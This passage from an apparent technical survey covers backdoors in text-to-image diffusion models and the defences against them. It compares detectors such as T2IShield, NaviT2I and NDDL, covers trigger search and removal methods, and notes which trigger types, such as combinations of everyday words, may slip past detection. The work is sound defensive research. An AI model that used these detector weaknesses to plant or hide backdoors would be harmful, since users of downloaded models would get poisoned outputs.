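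| Backdoor | BlackMirror: detected | BlackMirror: false alarms | UFID: detected | UFID: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object swap | 90% | 14% | 76% | 52% |
| EvilEdit | 86% | 10% | 67% | 38% |
| Personalisation attack | 96% | 0% | 74% | 52% |
| Encoder attack, target prompt | 100% | 4% | 100% | 60% |
| VillanDiffusion, fixed picture | 100% | 28% | 83% | 0% |
| BadT2I, patch | 96% | 16% | 84% | 60% |
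| Encoder attack, style | 100% | 20% | 65% | 68% |
| BadT2I, style | 96% | 28% | 88% | 60% |
| Average | 95% | 15% | 80% | 49% |

UFID did well when the target was a fixed picture, as expected from its design. On the encoder attack's style target, it flagged clean prompts slightly more often than triggered ones.

*BlackMirror* reports a false alarm rate below 5 percent for object swaps such as BadT2I and EvilEdit, but its results show 14 percent for BadT2I and 10 percent for EvilEdit. The test may also have been smaller than described. The paper reports 200 prompts for each pair of clean and target content, half of them with triggers, but several rows of its results are consistent with only 25 prompts with triggers and 25 without. At that size, each additional false alarm raises the rate by four percentage points.

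The detector could miss triggers made of everyday words, though nobody has reported testing this. In Naseh and colleagues' example, a prompt containing both "president" and "writing" adds a red tie to the picture. Because the president also appears in the picture, the second step may delete "president", which is half the trigger. The tie would then appear less often, and the detector would probably classify it as accidental.

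### Following the model's calculations

Access to the model's internals lets a detector look for signs of a backdoor before the picture is finished. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, use the cross-attention maps. Normally each word's map has its own shape, but with some triggers, such as VillanDiffusion's, the maps all become nearly alike. The simpler of T2IShield's two tests measures how much they differ:

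$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\rVert_F$$

Here $M^{(i)}$ is the map for token $i$ averaged over the denoising steps, $\bar M$ is the average of all the maps, and $L$ is the number of tokens. The test flags a prompt if $F$ is below 2.5.

Wang and colleagues explain that a trigger has to suppress the other words to force its own content into the picture. In the encoder attack, the maps may also look alike for a simpler reason. If the encoder gives a long request the embeddings of a short target text, many positions that should describe something hold only padding and probably won't produce distinct maps.

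The second test looks at how the maps vary together and passes the result to a classifier, which must first learn from clean and triggered examples. Wang and colleagues tried both tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using different triggers and targets from those in the training examples:

| Test | Encoder attack: detected | Encoder attack: precision | VillanDiffusion: detected | VillanDiffusion: precision |
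|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between maps | 97.8% | 92.5% | 95.8% | 66.1% |
| How maps vary together | 85.8% | 96.6% | 95.0% | 80.2% |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contained a trigger. If each test was run on equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, the simpler test's precision of 66.1 percent for VillanDiffusion means that it flagged about half the clean prompts. The second test would have flagged about 23 percent. Both add at most 0.25 percent to the time it takes to generate a picture.

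The signal doesn't appear in every attack. According to Chew and colleagues, Textual Inversion and EvilEdit don't make the maps alike. Both attacks put a new object into an otherwise normal scene, so the other words still correspond to their own parts of the picture.

NaviT2I, a 2025 method, measures how much each token in the prompt changes the model's neuron activity. A trigger has to alter the picture more than an ordinary word of the same length would, so it should cause an unusually large change. Unlike T2IShield, NaviT2I doesn't depend on attention maps becoming alike, which may be why it is better at detecting backdoors that swap one object for another.

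The most recent comparison dates from September 2026 and comes from *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*. Its own detector, NDDL, learns how image generation normally proceeds and flags prompts that depart from this. At each denoising step $t$, it makes a short numerical summary $r_t$ of the attention maps, the latent and the predicted noise. A small network $G$, trained only on clean prompts, predicts the next summary, and the detector measures the error:

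$$\hat r_{t+1} = r_t + G(r_t,t), \qquad E_t = \frac{1}{d}\lVert r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the summary. NDDL averages the error over short windows of steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's score. It sets the threshold by running more clean prompts and adding a chosen number of standard deviations to their mean score. The defender doesn't need any examples of backdoors.

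The paper supports this design with a short argument. Let $\eta$ be the largest prediction error on a normal step, and let $\delta$ be the extra change that the trigger causes. Measured as plain distances, the errors then satisfy

$$\text{clean error}\le\eta, \qquad \text{triggered error}\ge\lVert\delta\rVert-\eta$$

A threshold can separate the two for certain if $\lVert\delta\rVert$ exceeds $2\eta$, but the argument doesn't show that a backdoor must cause such a large change. With a perfect encoder attack, $\delta$ would be zero, because the denoiser would receive the same embeddings as for an ordinary prompt. NDDL still recognised encoder attacks almost every time, perhaps because real attacks don't match their targets perfectly. Entering the target text without a trigger would show whether NDDL reacts to the backdoor or to something about the target.

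The table gives the accuracy of five detectors on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. Random guessing would be 50 percent accurate. STEDF comes from the same paper as the STEBA attack.

| Detector | BadT2I, SD 1.5 | EvilEdit, SD 1.5 | MasqLoRA, SD 1.5 | Encoder attack, SD 1.5 | STEBA, SD 1.5 | Encoder attack, SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 71.5% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 62.0% | 52.7% | 42.2% |
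| T2IShield | 84.8% | 85.3% | 81.3% | 85.5% | 73.3% | – |
| NaviT2I | 96.3% | 94.8% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| STEDF | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 89.3% | – |
| NDDL | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% | 91.2% |

NDDL detected the same five attacks on SDXL with 97.2 to 98.7 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was 92.3 percent on PixArt-α, which, like Stable Diffusion 3.5, uses a diffusion transformer. The lower scores on the two transformer models suggest that detection is harder on them, but the Stable Diffusion 3.5 test covers only one attack and leaves out T2IShield and STEDF.

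The paper doesn't report false-alarm rates, but its accuracy figures limit how high they could be. For STEBA on Stable Diffusion 1.5, NDDL misjudged 64 of the 2,000 prompts. Even if all 64 were clean, its false-alarm rate would be only 6.4 percent. The same calculation gives a maximum of 17.6 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

NDDL needs all three kinds of information. When it used only one against BadT2I, its accuracy was 63.5 percent with the attention maps, 59.5 percent with the latent and 58.7 percent with the predicted noise. The middle denoising steps were the most useful. The researchers suggest that the trigger has little effect in the early steps and that clean prompts vary too much in the late ones.

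The comparison leaves out BlackMirror and triggers based on sentence structure or meaning. Detection rates are generally lower for attacks designed for stealth.

### Conflicting results and false alarms

Two of these papers tested the same three older detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and got very different results. *BlackMirror* gives detection and false-alarm rates instead of accuracy, so the last column shows the accuracy that those rates would produce with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts:

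| Detector and attack | Accuracy in NDDL's comparison | Accuracy in BlackMirror's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, EvilEdit | 85.3% | 34.8% |
| T2IShield, encoder attack | 85.5% | 56.2% |
| NaviT2I, EvilEdit | 94.8% | 72.0% |
| NaviT2I, encoder attack | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| UFID, EvilEdit | 62.5% | 64.4% |

The last column uses the version of the encoder attack that replaces the whole prompt, and the other paper doesn't say which version it tested. The two papers also took their prompts from different sources, and BlackMirror's samples may have been very small. T2IShield's low figure on EvilEdit is easier to believe, since EvilEdit reportedly doesn't produce the signal that T2IShield relies on. NDDL's lead comes from its inventors' own comparison, and no other group has yet run all the detectors on the same altered models.

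Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if triggers are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 prompts contain a trigger. At its average rates, BlackMirror would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 15,000 clean prompts, so only about one in 160 flagged prompts would contain a trigger. If the false-alarm rate were 1 percent, about one in 11 would. A service that blocked every flagged prompt would annoy many users for each attack it stopped. It could instead use a fast detector to choose prompts for a slower check.

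### Finding the trigger

To remove a backdoor, a defender usually has to know its trigger. T2IShield looks for the trigger in a flagged prompt by cutting the prompt in half, generating a picture from one half and checking whether it resembles the original picture. If it doesn't, T2IShield tries the other half. It then keeps halving the part that reproduces the picture until one token is left. If neither half reproduces the picture, it treats the prompt as a false alarm. The search takes about 39 seconds per prompt. It could easily fail when the trigger is a combination of words, such as "president" and "writing", because a cut may put them in different halves.

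NDDL replaces one token at a time with filler words such as "the" or "with", and recalculates the prompt's score $S$. For token $i$, it computes

$$C_i = S(\text{prompt}) - \operatorname{median}_{v}\, S(\text{prompt with token } i \text{ replaced by } v)$$

A large drop suggests that the token belongs to the trigger. Using several filler words makes the result less dependent on any one of them. The table shows how often each method identified every token of the trigger on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

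| Trigger | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 86.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Several words | 81.3% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Special character | 89.2% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Sentence | 73.8% | 81.5% | 89.2% |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, NDDL found the complete trigger 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for NaviT2I. The search is slow because a prompt of 20 tokens with nine filler words would need up to 180 extra runs of the model. It also assumes that the trigger consists of particular tokens, which isn't true when the trigger is a sentence structure or a meaning.

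### Removing the backdoor

Training the model further on clean pictures does little to change the denoiser's response to a rare trigger, because ordinary captions don't contain it. Zhai and colleagues found that BadT2I's patch backdoor survived this training, but soon disappeared when they put the trigger at the start of the clean pictures' captions. To remove a backdoor this way, a defender must know the trigger and ideally its position too.

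Wang and colleagues tried methods that people normally use to erase a concept, such as an artist's style, from an image model. They treated the trigger as the concept and gave it the same representation as an empty prompt. One method, ReFACT, edits the text encoder, while the other, UCE, edits the denoiser's cross-attention. The tests covered 16 triggers, half from the encoder attack and half from VillanDiffusion:

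| | Before removal | After UCE | After ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 97% | 20% | 1% |
| Similarity to pictures without the trigger | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

UCE usually stopped the target from appearing but didn't restore the picture the user asked for, so a success rate alone would make it look much better than it was. It also left three VillanDiffusion triggers, "coffee", "mignneko" and "kitty", working every time.

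ReFACT's success against VillanDiffusion is more surprising, because that backdoor is in the denoiser and ReFACT edits only the encoder. Presumably the edited encoder no longer produces the embedding that activates the backdoor. If so, restoring the original encoder would make the backdoor work again. Giving "coffee" the representation of an empty prompt could also stop the model from drawing coffee when users ask for it.

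Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, retrain the denoiser with the backdoored model as its own teacher. A frozen copy receives a clean prompt, such as "A majestic castle on a hill". The copy in training receives the same prompt with the trigger, and learns to respond as the frozen copy does. The loss combines the difference between their noise predictions with the difference between their attention maps:

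$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{attn}}$$

The best results came with $\alpha = 0.5$. With $\alpha = 1$, which ignores the noise predictions, the method removed nothing.

The frozen copy has no attention map for the trigger, because its prompt doesn't contain one. The researchers therefore tried three substitutes: random noise, a black image and the map of a random word. They tested the method on BadT2I's patch and black-and-white style in Stable Diffusion 1.4. People checked the pictures for 100 triggered prompts and counted those without the target:

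| Method | Patch removed | Style removed |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the trigger as a concept | 20% | 59% |
| Training on clean pictures with the trigger in the captions | 97% | 81% |
| Copying the noise predictions only | 97% | 90% |
| Also copying attention, noise for the trigger | 100% | 85% |
| Also copying attention, black image for the trigger | 98% | 93% |
| Also copying attention, random word for the trigger | 45% | 76% |

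The abstract's figures of 100 and 93 percent come from different versions of the method. With 100 prompts, the gaps between 97, 98 and 100 percent are too small to rank the methods. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues consider the second method in the table impractical because a defender rarely has the original clean pictures, but Zhai and colleagues' test suggests that other captioned pictures would also work.

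The defender may need only part of the trigger to remove a backdoor. For a patch backdoor with the trigger "New Trigger", training with "New" alone removed the patch from 99 percent of the pictures, and training with "Trigger" alone removed it from 95 percent. This is possibly because each word had become a trigger by itself, as happened in the first version of "I love diffusion". A backdoor that reacts only to the whole phrase might be harder to remove this way.

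The method also assumes that removing the trigger doesn't change the prompt's meaning. This is true of a zero-width space, but if the defender deletes "beautiful cat" from a request for a beautiful cat, the teacher's prompt no longer mentions a cat. The defender could delete only "beautiful", after checking that "cat" alone doesn't set off the backdoor. When the trigger is the single word "dog", as in most of TWIST's tests, deleting it removes the dog from the request.

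Concept erasure can fail if the model already has a backdoor. Erasing a subject normally means training the model to ignore the subject's name. A hidden trigger for the same subject may not resemble that name, so it could still make the model generate the subject after the owner believes it is gone.

### Checking files and captions

A user who knows which text encoder a model should contain can compare the model's encoder with the publisher's copy using a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file. The checksum almost certainly changes if even one weight is different, so the user could detect an altered encoder without knowing the trigger. Loading the publisher's copy would then remove the backdoor if it was entirely in the encoder.

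Legitimate fine-tuning or saving the weights in another format also changes a file's checksum, so a mismatch with the publisher's copy doesn't prove an attack. The check is most useful for components that people rarely alter, such as CLIP's text encoder. A newly trained denoiser or adapter has no original to compare against. If the publisher's copy already contains the backdoor, the checksums will match and the check will miss it.

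Someone who trains a model can first filter the captions, for example by normalising the text to remove lookalike characters and invisible spaces. Normalisation would not catch Naseh and colleagues' true but incomplete captions, and neither would checking that captions fit their pictures. Filtering captions or protecting the captioning software doesn't help people who download a model that already has a backdoor.
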